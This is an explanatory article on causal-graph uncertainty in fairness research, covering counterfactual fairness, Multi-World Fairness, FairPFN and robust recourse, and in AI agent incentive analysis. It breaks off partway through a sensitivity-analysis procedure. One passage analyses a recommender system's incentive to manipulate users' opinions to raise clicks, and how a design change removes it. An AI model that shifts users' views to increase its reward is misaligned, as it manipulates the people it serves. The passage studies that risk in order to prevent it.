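# Uncertainty over the causal graph in fairness research and agent incentive research

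## Causal graphs and why data rarely settle them

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. Scientists in many disciplines use these graphs to predict the effects of a change before anyone makes it. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of discrimination in automated decisions, use them to ask whether a protected attribute such as race or sex affects a decision about a person. Researchers who study agent incentives, a branch of AI safety, use them to ask which parts of the world an AI system has reason to influence. In both fields, the answer depends on where the arrows go, and the analyst usually draws them from background knowledge.

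### A structural causal model of graduation

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) describes a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time, to decide whom to admit to an honours programme. The university knows each student's race A, whether the student has a job J, weekly study hours S and, for past students, graduation Y. It has no record of motivation U, which also matters. In one of the paper's graphs, race influences whether a student needs a job, the job affects study, and study affects graduation (A→J→S→Y). Motivation affects both study and graduation (U→S and U→Y). The university's evidence for the first arrow is a US statistic that 25% of Asian-American full-time students had jobs, compared with at least 35% of students of other races.

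A structural causal model is a causal graph plus the equations and noise distributions that generate each variable. Russell and colleagues leave most of their functions general. In the version below, the numbers are invented, J is weekly hours of paid work, and A is 1 for one racial group and 0 for another.

J = 10A + N

S = 20 − 0.5J + 4U

Y = 1 if S + 2U is at least 22, and 0 otherwise

N stands for everything besides race that leads a student to take paid work. N and U are independent of race and of each other. Each equation is the mechanism of the variable on its left, meaning the rule for how that variable depends on its direct causes.

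An intervention changes the system from outside. Setting J to zero, written do(J = 0), replaces the first equation with J = 0 and leaves the other two alone. Giving every student zero hours of paid work in this way keeps the racial mix of the group the same, whereas selecting only the students who happen to have no job would change it, because race influences employment. A softer intervention replaces a mechanism with another mechanism instead of a constant. For example, a bursary that halved the racial gap in working hours would change the first equation to J = 5A + N.

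A counterfactual describes what would have happened to one individual, here a student, had some variable been different. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework, which both fields use, calculating it takes three steps. Suppose a student has A = 1, works 12 hours and studies 18.

1. Abduction: infer the unrecorded variables from the recorded ones. Here 12 = 10 + N gives N = 2, and 18 = 20 − 6 + 4U gives U = 1.
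2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question. Set A = 0.
3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the inferred values. Now J = 2 and S = 20 − 1 + 4 = 23.

This student does not graduate on time, because 18 + 2 is less than 22. With A = 0, the total would have been 25 and the student would have graduated. When the records do not determine N and U exactly, abduction gives a probability distribution over them, so the counterfactual is also a distribution.

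### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this calculation into a criterion for predictors. Write Ŷ for the prediction, X for the recorded facts about a person other than the protected attribute, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction the person would receive if A were set to a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

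for every prediction y, every combination of facts x and a, and every alternative value a′. Both sides condition on the same actual person. Only the value of A inside the model changes, along with whatever A influences.

An honours programme that ranked students by study hours would fail the test, since the student above has 18 hours and would have had 23. A ranking by motivation would pass, because U = 1 either way. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of A, meaning that no chain of arrows from A reaches them. A descendant can still enter the formula if the dependence on A cancels out. For example, the university cannot record U, but in this model it can compute (S − 20 + 0.5J)/4, which equals U.

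Withholding race from a predictor is not enough to make it fair. In another of their examples, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the predictor uses only the colour of the car, it overestimates that group's risk and the insurer overcharges them. In a linear model, a predictor that also uses race can subtract the group's preference for red cars and recover aggressiveness, which makes it the fair one. This judgement about which predictor is fair depends entirely on the causal graph.

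### Causal influence diagrams

Incentive researchers need to mark which variables an agent chooses and which it tries to increase. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as an acyclic causal graph whose variables are divided into decisions, utilities, and the rest, usually called chance variables. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a decision rule. With that rule in place, the diagram and the remaining equations form an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions and counterfactuals work as before. With several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, the diagram becomes a game graph.

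One example is a system that recommends posts. The choice of posts D is the decision, the user's opinion O is a chance variable, and clicks C are the utility. Posts affect clicks both directly (D→C) and by changing the user's opinion (D→O→C). The designers want clicks but do not want the system to get them by changing the user's opinion. The notation has since been used for language-model agents. For example, *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) includes a diagram in which a coding agent decides whether to run a script, with helpfulness and safety as utilities.

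An analyst who sets up either kind of model may not know which arrows exist and which way they point, whether unrecorded common causes lie behind the recorded variables, what the equations are, or which variables belong in the diagram and how they should be labelled. More data helps with only some of these.

### The arrows

The joint distribution of a chain X→Y→Z factorises as P(x)P(y|x)P(z|y). Since P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y) and P(y)P(z|y) = P(z)P(y|z), the same distribution can also be written as P(z)P(y|z)P(x|y), which is the factorisation for the reversed chain X←Y←Z. The two graphs can therefore generate exactly the same distributions. Both chains and the fork X←Y→Z imply a single independence, between X and Z once Y is known. In the collider X→Y←Z, X and Z are independent, but they generally become dependent among cases that share a value of Y.

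Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, found that two acyclic graphs without hidden common causes imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two outer variables have no arrow between them. All the graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. A partially directed graph summarises the class by keeping each arrow whose direction is the same in every member and showing the remaining connections as plain lines (*Towards Realistic Models of Change*, 2026). For example, X−Y−Z summarises the class containing the chain, its reversal and the fork.

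Background knowledge about the direction of one arrow can also settle the direction of another. Suppose the university's records on race, job and study yield A−J−S. This class contains three graphs, and two of them have an arrow from job to race. Since nobody's job causes their race, only A→J→S is left.

Data cannot identify even the class without assumptions. Causal discovery, the inference of causal graphs from observations or experiments, commonly relies on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph and not from a numerical coincidence. In the model above, race reduces study by five hours through paid work. If race also raised study by five hours through another route, the effects would cancel, and race and study would look unrelated although two causal paths connect them.

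How much ambiguity remains depends on whether the graph is sparse or dense. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) reports that classes on ten variables contain 3.731 graphs on average, and that about 27% of classes contain just one. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, point out that such averages give every graph equal weight, and most possible graphs are dense. Real causal structures are probably sparse, and sparse graphs contain many reversible arrows, which are arrows whose two ends have the same other direct causes. If k reversible arrows have no endpoints in common, there are at least 2^k equivalent graphs. When each variable has a bounded number of neighbours on average, the expected size of the class grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the small averages probably understate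 the ambiguity in practice.

Experiments can distinguish causal graphs that produce identical observational data. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, gives an extreme case in which one variable is a fair coin and every other variable copies its single parent. The variables are then all zeros or all ones however the arrows are arranged, so with ten variables, a billion trees produce the same observations. Forcing one variable to zero reveals its descendants, because they always become zero while the rest remain fair coins. Repeating this for each variable recovers the whole tree. Incentive researchers can often run such experiments on software. Fairness researchers cannot assign anyone a race, although they can randomise the name on a job application.

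### Unmeasured confounders

An unmeasured confounder is an unrecorded common cause of two recorded variables. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear model in which Z influences both A and Y, and A influences Y. If every coefficient is 1, then A = Z + noise and Y = A + Z + noise, where Z and the two noise terms are independent and standard normal. Intervening to raise A by one unit raises Y by 1. In the data, though, cases whose A is one unit higher have a Y that is 1.5 units higher on average, because they also tend to have a higher Z. If Z is not recorded, a rival model with no confounder and an effect of 1.5 fits the data on A and Y exactly as well, however large the sample.

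If there are no unmeasured confounders, an analyst who knows the graph can predict the effects of interventions from observational data. The analyst multiplies together the probability of each variable given its direct causes, leaving out the probabilities for variables set by the intervention. With hidden common causes, this can fail even when the analyst knows which variables share them. Emadi constructs systems of 2m variables in which the observational data and the graph, including its hidden links, are compatible with 2^m different sets of answers about interventions. Hidden common causes also make the graph harder to learn. Jahn and colleagues show that once they are allowed, equivalent graphs can differ in which pairs of variables are directly connected, not only in the direction of the connections.

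Hidden causes are a particular problem when the data come from a selected group. Loftus and colleagues imagine police records in which, among people the police stopped, drug possession is more common in one race. Two explanations fit these records. Race may affect drug possession, for instance through economic status. Alternatively, race may have no effect on drug possession, but both race and some unrecorded circumstance H could influence whom the police stop, while H also influences drug possession. In that case, looking only at people who were stopped creates an association between race and H, and therefore between race and drug possession.

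Kusner and colleagues assume that race and the outcome have no common cause, which they say one would expect for demographic attributes. The assumption is convenient, but if it were false, nothing in a typical dataset of applicants would show it.

### The equations

Someone who knows the full graph and has run every possible experiment may still not know the equations. For example, let U be an unrecorded fair coin and A a protected attribute, each with values 0 and 1. In one model Y = U, and in another Y = A xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of A and U is 1.

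| Coin U | Y = U, with A set to 0 | Y = U, with A set to 1 | Y = A xor U, with A set to 0 | Y = A xor U, with A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column contains one 0 and one 1, so each intervention on A gives Y = 1 half the time under either model, and no experiment on A can tell the models apart. The rows show how they differ for individuals. Under Y = U, changing A never alters anyone's outcome, while under the other equation it reverses everyone's. If Y is a decision about a person, the first rule is counterfactually fair and the second violates counterfactual fairness for everyone. Loftus and colleagues use an equivalent example to argue against fairness criteria that compare only group averages under intervention, since the second rule also satisfies those criteria.

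The ambiguity remains even if we consider only models with an arrow from A to Y, which excludes Y = U. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) treats a binary cause and effect as a mixture of four responses: always 0, always 1, copy the cause, or reverse it. In the coin example, if a share λ of people would get 0 regardless of A, the share whose outcome would flip with A is 1 − 2λ. The experimental results are consistent with any λ from 0 to one half, so the proportion of people treated unfairly could be anything from none to all. The graph includes the arrow in every case except λ = one half, where no one is treated unfairly.

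*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data leave interventional and counterfactual quantities underdetermined. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable even with experimental data on every variable, and they recommend treating the untested parts of a model as provisional conjectures. This concession matters because their own definition of fairness is counterfactual.

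### Variables and labels

The analyst also has to decide which variables to include in the diagram. Kusner and colleagues discuss a lender who starts with a single arrow from race to loan default. A finer model puts employment between the two, with the employer's prejudice and the applicant's qualifications as background causes of employment. Race is a cause of default in both models, but only the finer one includes qualifications, which race does not influence and which a fair predictor could therefore use. No test of independence can settle whether such a variable exists separately from the history that produced it.

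Incentive analysis also requires deciding which variables to label as decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour were its actions to affect the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so its output is not a decision. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does qualify as an agent. Similarly, once a trained AI system's decision rule no longer changes, the training process is an agent on this account but the frozen system generally is not. The correct label therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. To represent this kind of adaptation, the paper uses a mechanised causal graph, which adds a node for each variable's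 mechanism and arrows showing which mechanisms respond to which.

### How one arrow reverses a verdict

In the university example, the formula (S − 20 + 0.5J)/4 equals motivation, U, under the original graph, so the honours programme is counterfactually fair. Russell and colleagues note that one might also suspect that race directly affects study. If we add that arrow, so that S = 20 − 0.5J − 4A + 4U, the formula equals U − A. Every student's score would then change by one point if their race changed, so the same predictor, applied to the same students, is counterfactually unfair.

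Data could reveal this arrow under favourable conditions, because without it, race and study are independent among students who work the same hours. But suppose motivated students study more and also take fewer jobs. Race and motivation then both influence J, so they become associated among students who work the same hours. Race would predict study in this group whether or not the extra arrow exists, and we could no longer use the test to tell which graph is right.

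In the recommendation example, the question is whether the system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinion, meaning a reason to influence that opinion in order to raise its own utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through the variable to a utility. The diagram here allows it because it contains the path D→O→C, but would not if the arrow O→C were removed. Everitt and colleagues propose to remove the incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing the real user's opinion does not increase the reward. They acknowledge that their method requires the causal relationships to be known, and add that many of these follow from the design of the system. The arrow from opinions to clicks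 in the original system does not, since it is a fact about people. An analyst who left it out by mistake would wrongly conclude that the system had no incentive to influence its users' opinions.

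## Training one predictor to be fair under several causal models

An analyst who cannot tell which causal graph is right could look for a predictor that is fair under all the plausible ones. Russell and colleagues developed a training method for this called Multi-World Fairness. The analyst supplies several plausible structural causal models, and the method trains one predictor to be approximately counterfactually fair in each of them.

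Candidate models can differ in three ways, according to the paper. Analysts may disagree about the arrows, for example whether race affects study hours other than through paid work. They may agree about the arrows but disagree about the unrecorded variables, such as how much of the variation in study hours reflects motivation and how much is noise. They may also disagree about which effects of race count as unfair. A strict meritocrat might argue that study hours should keep their actual value when we imagine a student's race being different. The student in the earlier example, who studies 18 hours and would have studied 23 if their race were different, then counts as studying 18 either way, and a ranking by study hours passes the test. This dispute is moral, so no data could settle it, but an analyst can still express the meritocrat's view as a candidate model in which changing race does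 not change study hours.

### Why exact fairness leaves only constant predictors

Suppose a law school predicts grades from two test scores, x₁ and x₂, with the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and does not use race as an input. In causal model 1 of this invented example, changing an applicant's race shifts x₁ by 0.4 and x₂ by 0.8. In causal model 2, it shifts x₁ by 0.8 and x₂ by 0.4. The prediction then shifts by 0.4w₁ + 0.8w₂ in model 1 and by 0.8w₁ + 0.4w₂ in model 2.

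A predictor is exactly counterfactually fair in both models only if both expressions equal zero. The first gives w₁ = −2w₂, and substituting this into the second gives −1.2w₂ = 0, so both weights are zero and every applicant gets the same prediction. Either model alone would allow a predictor that uses the scores. For example, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.25 is exactly fair in model 1.

Each additional model adds an equation, and Russell and colleagues argue that in the limit only constant predictors satisfy all of them. How soon this happens depends on the number of inputs. If the law school also used race as an input, weights of 1 on each score and −1.2 on race would be exactly fair in both models, because race shifts the sum of the scores by 1.2 in each. The same predictor would not be exactly fair in a third model where race shifts each score by 0.4.

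The problem is worse when a model gives a probability distribution over counterfactuals instead of a single value. With one such model, the analyst can build the predictor from an unrecorded variable, such as motivation, that stays the same when race changes. But a quantity that stays the same in one model's counterfactuals may change in another's. If the noise is Gaussian, any two scores could be the ones the same applicant would have had under different races, so requiring fairness under even two models may rule out every predictor that isn't constant.

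### Approximate counterfactual fairness

Russell and colleagues therefore tolerate small differences. Let f be the predictor, and let x(a′) be the recorded facts a person would have had if their protected attribute were a′ instead of a. When a model gives a single value for x(a′), the predictor satisfies (ε, 0)-approximate counterfactual fairness if

|f(x(a), a) − f(x(a′), a′)| ≤ ε

for every person and every alternative a′. When the model gives only a distribution, the predictor satisfies (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness if

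P(|f(X(a), a) − f(X(a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε limits how far a prediction may move, and δ limits the probability of a larger movement. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, for each applicant, the model must imply at least a 70% chance that changing their race would have moved their prediction by no more than 0.1.

In the test score example, ε = 0.1 is enough to allow a predictor that is not constant.

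| Weights on the two scores | Shift in model 1 | Shift in model 2 | Within ε = 0.1 in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| 0.5 and −0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | No |
| −0.25 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | No |
| 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

The predictor in the last row scores applicants by the difference between their two tests, which may be a poor guide to their grades. If good results on both tests predict good grades, the law school would want both weights to be positive, but equal positive weights above 0.083 each make the shift exceed 0.1. The tolerance allows the predictor to vary but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

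### The training objective

To find an accurate predictor within the tolerance, the method adds a penalty for unfairness to the usual measure of prediction error. For n people and m candidate models, it minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{a′ ≠ aᵢ} μⱼ(f, xᵢ, aᵢ, a′)

where i runs over people, j runs over models, and μⱼ measures how unfairly the predictor treats a person according to model j. The number λ sets how much accuracy the method will give up to reduce unfairness.

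The obvious choice for μⱼ is 1 when the prediction moves by more than ε and 0 otherwise. But this function jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its slope does not tell a training algorithm which way to adjust the weights. Russell and colleagues replace it with

μⱼ = max{0, |f(x(a), a) − f(x(a′), a′)| − ε}

which is zero within the tolerance and then grows in proportion to the excess. For models that give a distribution, they average this quantity over sampled counterfactuals. With ε = 0.1, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in the example produce a penalty of 0.5 in each model, and weights of 0.25 and −0.25 produce none.

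The full procedure has four steps.

1. Fit each candidate model to the training data.
2. For each person, use each model to sample the facts that person would have had under every other value of the protected attribute.
3. For each λ in a list, train a predictor by gradient descent on batches of real people and their counterfactual versions.
4. Choose one of these predictors. If the models are deterministic, take the smallest λ for which the fairness condition holds. Otherwise, take the λ that gives the desired δ.

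With λ = 0, the procedure trains a predictor with no fairness requirement. A large enough λ makes the penalty dominate, so the predictor satisfies the condition with δ = 0. But too large a value reduces accuracy and causes numerical problems. The analyst needs the causal models only during training. The finished predictor takes ordinary inputs, so it can replace an existing one directly.

For predictors that are linear in their weights, the penalty is convex in the weights, not linear as the paper claims. In the example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.5 in each model and so do weights of −0.5 and −0.5, whereas a linear function would change sign. Convex means that the penalty at any mixture of two sets of weights is never above the same mixture of their two penalties. This is enough to support the paper's conclusion that standard methods find the best solution, because when a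 convex penalty is added to a convex loss, every local minimum is also a global minimum. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks. It also does not fully cover δ, because the penalty measures the average size of the excess, whereas δ limits how often there is any excess. For a given δ, there may be no λ that produces the most accurate acceptable predictor.

### The law school and COMPAS experiments

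Russell and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, using two candidate models for each. The first dataset comes from a Law School Admission Council survey of more than 20,000 students at 163 US law schools. The task is to predict first-year grades from undergraduate grades and an entrance exam score. The experiment includes only black and white students, because earlier work had found the largest counterfactual effects between these groups.

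In both models, race influences undergraduate grades, the exam score and first-year grades. In one, each of these three variables also has its own independent error term. In the other, a single unrecorded variable, the student's knowledge, influences all three. The models therefore differ in what stays the same when we imagine the same student with a different race.

The researchers trained linear predictors on a random 80% of the data, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over five runs. For each ε and δ, they chose the smallest λ for which the fairness condition held for 95% of individuals in both models. Accuracy fell as they tightened ε, and changing δ further adjusted the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

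The second dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and comes from the news organisation ProPublica. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The inputs include race, age, type of crime, prior offences, juvenile offences and COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Both causal models contain two unrecorded factors, juvenile criminality and adult criminality. Only one has arrows from the type of crime, prior offences and juvenile offences to the COMPAS score.

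The split, the number of runs and the 95% criterion were the same, but this time the researchers trained both a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network. At small values of δ, both predictors were clearly more accurate than a constant predictor, and approached the accuracy of unrestricted predictors as ε increased. The neural network benefited more from a larger δ, until the fairness requirement became so loose that the logistic regression caught up (for instance, at δ = 0.5 and ε ≥ 0.13).

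These results are evidence that the optimisation works, but weaker evidence that the method copes with serious disagreement about causes, because the candidate models are similar. In both COMPAS models, race influences every recorded variable except age, and the law school models all have the same arrows between recorded variables. Neither experiment includes a model in which race has no effect on a score or an arrow is reversed. The fairness standard is also looser than the definition, which has to hold for everyone. The 95% criterion exempts one person in twenty, and at δ = 0.5 the other nineteen need only a 50% chance that their prediction would have stayed within ε.

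### The reviewers' objections

The conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS, published three reviews of the paper by Russell and colleagues. One reviewer called it an important theoretical advance, but all three doubted that it was practical as it stood.

The second reviewer asked where the candidate models would come from. Researchers who say they don't know the true causal model usually have only observational data, not a list of fully specified models. The authors replied that the models could come from experts or from causal discovery algorithms such as PC and FCI. The reviewer found this "somewhat misleading", because such algorithms almost never identify a single graph, and even when they do, they don't provide the equations and noise distributions needed to calculate counterfactuals. The reviewer still doubted that the approach was feasible.

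This objection is partly right. The training procedure estimates the numerical parameters from data, so the analyst does not have to know them in advance. But the analyst must still choose the graph, the form of the equations and the type of noise. As the earlier coin example showed, two sets of equations can make the same predictions for all observations and experiments but different predictions for every individual.

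The first reviewer raised a related concern about unmeasured confounders. A hidden cause may combine many factors, and the counterfactuals depend heavily on how the analyst represents it. The reviewer suggested training on many different representations at once, and asked why the experiments used so few models. The published experiments still use two per dataset. The main obstacle to using more seems to be that each model adds a constraint, so a long list of models pushes the predictor towards a constant. Computation seems to be a smaller problem, since each extra model adds only one term to the penalty.

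The third reviewer asked how to weight the models and noted that the paper does not compare its trade-off strategy with any alternative. In the published method, every model has equal weight in the penalty, and the final predictor has to satisfy the fairness condition in all of them. An implausible model therefore restricts the predictor as much as a well-supported one. For example, if someone added an implausible third model to the test score example, in which race shifts the first score by 2 and does not affect the second, then with ε = 0.1 the weight on the first score could not exceed 0.05, however weak the evidence for that model.

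### The case against averaging

A Bayesian would assign a probability to each candidate model, find the best fair predictor for each, and average their predictions. Russell and colleagues reject this approach because the averaged prediction may be very unfair in one model or even in all of them. They also argue that regulators may require a company to show that the worst violation across all viable models is probably small, and averaging would not ensure this.

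The test score example illustrates the first reason. Weights of 0.5 and −0.25 are exactly fair in model 1, as are weights of −0.25 and 0.5 in model 2. If the two models are equally probable, the averaged predictor has weights of 0.125 and 0.125. Changing an applicant's race then shifts the prediction by 0.15 in both models, so the averaged predictor is fair in neither. This shift also exceeds the tolerance of 0.1 that the weights 0.25 and −0.25 satisfied.

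Russell and colleagues are more open to averaging a single predictor's unfairness across models, which they suggest when there are very many models. Averaging keeps a far-fetched model from having too much influence, but it can hide a serious violation. Suppose model 1 has a probability of 95% and the law school uses the weights 0.5 and −0.25. The prediction shifts by 0.3 in model 2, which is 0.2 above the tolerance, but the average excess across the two models is only 0.01. If model 2 is right, race affects every applicant's prediction by three times the permitted amount.

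An average can mislead in the same way when an analyst checks an existing predictor. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) generate many plausible graphs from data, fit a linear causal model to each, and calculate the share of negative decisions that would become positive if the protected attribute changed. They contrast this with the hand-crafted models of Russell and colleagues. In one synthetic test, the average share was 21%, but the 95% interval across graphs ran from 0 to 68%. When the researchers ruled out arrows into the protected attribute, the average rose to 60%, with an interval from 50% to 71%. This restriction kept a third of the graphs (109 of 327), and 21% is about a third of 60%. The protected attribute therefore probably had no effect on the decision in roughly two-thirds of the original graphs and a large effect in the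 rest, in which case almost none of them would have had a share near 21%.

### FairPFN

Later researchers nevertheless built a predictor that averages over causal models. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, trained to make fair predictions without a causal graph from the user. A longer paper, also called *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025), describes a version trained on about 1.5 million synthetic causal models.

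For each synthetic model, a program generates a table of people with a protected attribute, other features and an outcome. It then removes every arrow that leaves the protected attribute and generates the outcomes again. The network takes the original table as input and learns to predict the second set of outcomes. An analyst can then give the trained network a real dataset with the protected attribute marked, and the network makes its predictions without further training.

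According to Robertson and colleagues, the network approximates the following average, where φ is a causal model, D is the dataset and y is the outcome without the influence of the protected attribute:

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

Each model's prediction counts in proportion to how well the model fits the data, p(D | φ), and how probable it was beforehand, p(φ). This is close to the averaging that Russell and colleagues rejected. More data cannot change the relative weight of two models that generate the same observational distribution, because they fit every dataset equally well. Their relative weight depends entirely on p(φ), which in practice is how often the program that generated the training data produced models like them.

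Robertson and colleagues (2024) claim that FairPFN removes the need for access to the correct causal model, but it still relies on causal assumptions, which are built into its synthetic training data. Every causal model used to generate that data has a single binary protected attribute that nothing else in the model influences. When the researchers tested the network on datasets in which other variables influenced the protected attribute, or which had several protected attributes, it behaved like an ordinary classifier. On the law school data, it reduced the effect of race, but its predictions were more strongly correlated with sex than those of an unrestricted predictor.

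FairPFN did well where the assumptions held. The 2025 paper tested it on 600 synthetic datasets of six causal types. On 40% of them, no competing method beat it on fairness or accuracy without doing worse on the other, even though some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. On real data, changing race moved individual predictions by less than 0.05 for law students. For a census dataset on income, the paper's main text gives a maximum of 0.2, but a caption in its appendix gives 0.75, with an average of 0.01. If the caption is right, changing race had a very large effect on at least one person's prediction, even though the average effect was negligible.

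These tests do not answer the objection to averaging, because Robertson and colleagues measured fairness on each real dataset under one assumed graph, and the objection concerns how unfair an averaged prediction might be under the others. The choice of graph is also unsettled. The 2024 paper describes the graphs for both datasets as widely agreed upon, but the 2025 paper adds two arrows to Kusner and colleagues' law school model, from undergraduate grades to the entrance exam and from the exam to first-year grades. A more direct test would measure the fairness of FairPFN's predictions under both of the law school models that Russell and colleagues used. The 2025 paper does not cite their work.

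### Requiring success in every graph or in most of them

Research on recourse, or advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision, compares the two approaches more closely. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rejected mortgage applicant. The data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the advice that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either graph.

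Li and colleagues' first algorithm looks for the action that takes the least effort among those that work in every graph of a Markov equivalence class. The second gives each graph a weight and accepts an action if it works in graphs that hold a chosen share of the total weight, such as 80%. Li and colleagues do not cite Multi-World Fairness, but their first algorithm has the same structure, with one decision and a separate condition for each model. Their second algorithm allows an action to fail completely in some graphs, which lets the analyst disregard an implausible one. Russell and colleagues instead allow a small violation in every model, so even an implausible model still constrains the predictor.

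The second algorithm averages an action's success or failure across the graphs, rather than the classifier's scores. Li and colleagues explain that a very high score in one graph could otherwise compensate for failures in several others. They tested this on simulated data with known equations, so they could check whether the advice would have worked.

| Rule for accepting an action | People offered an action, 3 variables | Offered actions that worked, 3 variables | People offered an action, 20 variables | Offered actions that worked, 20 variables |
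|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in every graph | 91.7% | 100% | 36.3% | 100% |
| Works in 80% of graphs by weight | 93.6% | 84.4% | 44.7% | 32.2% |
| Average score is high enough | 99.3% | 4.0% | 44.7% | 32.5% |

The set-up guaranteed the 100% in the first row. The true graph was always among the candidates and the equations were correct, so an action that worked in every candidate graph had to work in the true one. The 4% is low partly because of which graph generated the data. The average score can pass only if at least one of the six candidate graphs gives a passing score, so if the experimenters had picked the true graph at random from the six, at least a sixth of the actions would have worked.

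With 20 variables, an action that works in 16 of 20 graphs would succeed at least 80% of the time if the true graph were a random choice from the 20, but the measured rate was 32%. The variables form a chain, and people can change only the first and the last. In the true graph, the first variable influences all the others. In the other 19 candidates, its only arrow points towards it, so changing it affects nothing else. Giving every graph the same weight therefore amounts to a strong assumption about what the first variable does, because 95% of the total weight goes to graphs that share the same mistake about it. An action can then satisfy the 80% rule without working in the one correct graph.

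The pattern was similar when Li and colleagues had to estimate the equations from 128 observations. Among 1,000 people facing the 20-variable problem, the algorithm that requires an action to work under every candidate graph found 341 actions, of which 251 worked. The 80% rule found 436, of which 184 worked. Relying on one candidate graph picked at random did almost as well, finding 433 actions, of which 181 worked.

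Unequal weights can help or harm. In a separate test with 500 people, equal weights at the 80% threshold produced 205 actions, of which 162 worked. The researchers then put most of the weight on an incorrect graph, chosen because it exaggerated the benefits of low-effort actions. The number of actions rose to 258, but only 38 worked. Because this case was designed to be harmful, it doesn't show how often bad weights would arise in practice, but an analyst who sees only the number of accepted actions could mistake worse weights for better ones.

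Requiring an action to succeed in every graph may rule out every action. Suppose a person can change only one variable, the decision depends on another, and the data don't show which way the arrow between them points. In some graphs it points towards the variable the person can change, so nothing they do affects the decision. Li and colleagues built an example in which the algorithm found an action for all 100 people when there were 15 candidate graphs, for 38 when there were 18, and for none when there were 20. In Multi-World Fairness, the equivalent outcome is a constant predictor.

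In a simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs, where applicants could not directly change their savings, this drawback outweighed the benefit. The algorithm that requires an action to succeed in every graph found actions for only 19 of 1,000 applicants, and 17 of these worked. Requiring success in half the graphs produced 202 actions, of which 186 worked. Using a single graph picked at random produced 143 actions, of which 121 worked.

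## Measuring how wrong assumptions change a fairness verdict

Multi-World Fairness needs a list of candidate models, but a hidden cause can have any strength, so no finite list covers every possibility. Sensitivity analysis instead keeps one graph and calculates how much a conclusion can change when an assumption is wrong by a given amount.

Suppose an analyst estimates that belonging to a disadvantaged group lowers exam scores by 0.5. To make a predictor fair, the analyst adds 0.5 to every score from that group. An unmeasured confounder could have distorted the estimate by up to 0.2 in either direction, so the true reduction lies between 0.3 and 0.7. At either extreme, changing a person's group would still shift their corrected score by 0.2, because the correction would be too large or too small by that amount. A regulator who tolerates a shift of up to 0.1 could therefore accept the predictor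 only if the distortion is at most 0.1.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces this kind of reasoning to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a hidden cause of a given strength, recalculates the effect, and increases the strength until the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Experts then judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

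### Correlated noise as a hidden cause

Kilbertus and colleagues adapted this procedure to counterfactual fairness. Their main example uses the law school data, in which race, A, influences both undergraduate grades G and the entrance exam score L:

G = g(A) + ε_G

L = h(A, G) + ε_L

The error terms ε_G and ε_L stand for everything else that affects each score. Suppose unrecorded family support improves both scores. Students with a lot of support will then do better on both than the equations predict, so the error terms will be correlated. The method uses this correlation, p, to represent the hidden cause without modeling the cause itself.

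For two variables, the calculation has five steps.

1. Fit the equations on the assumption that p = 0, and train a predictor that uses only the estimated error terms. If the assumption is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
2. Fit the same equations again with p fixed at some other value, such as 0.3.
3. Use this second model to calculate the scores each student would have had if their race were different.
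4. Put those counterfactual scores through the first model's equations to get new error terms, and feed these to the predictor.
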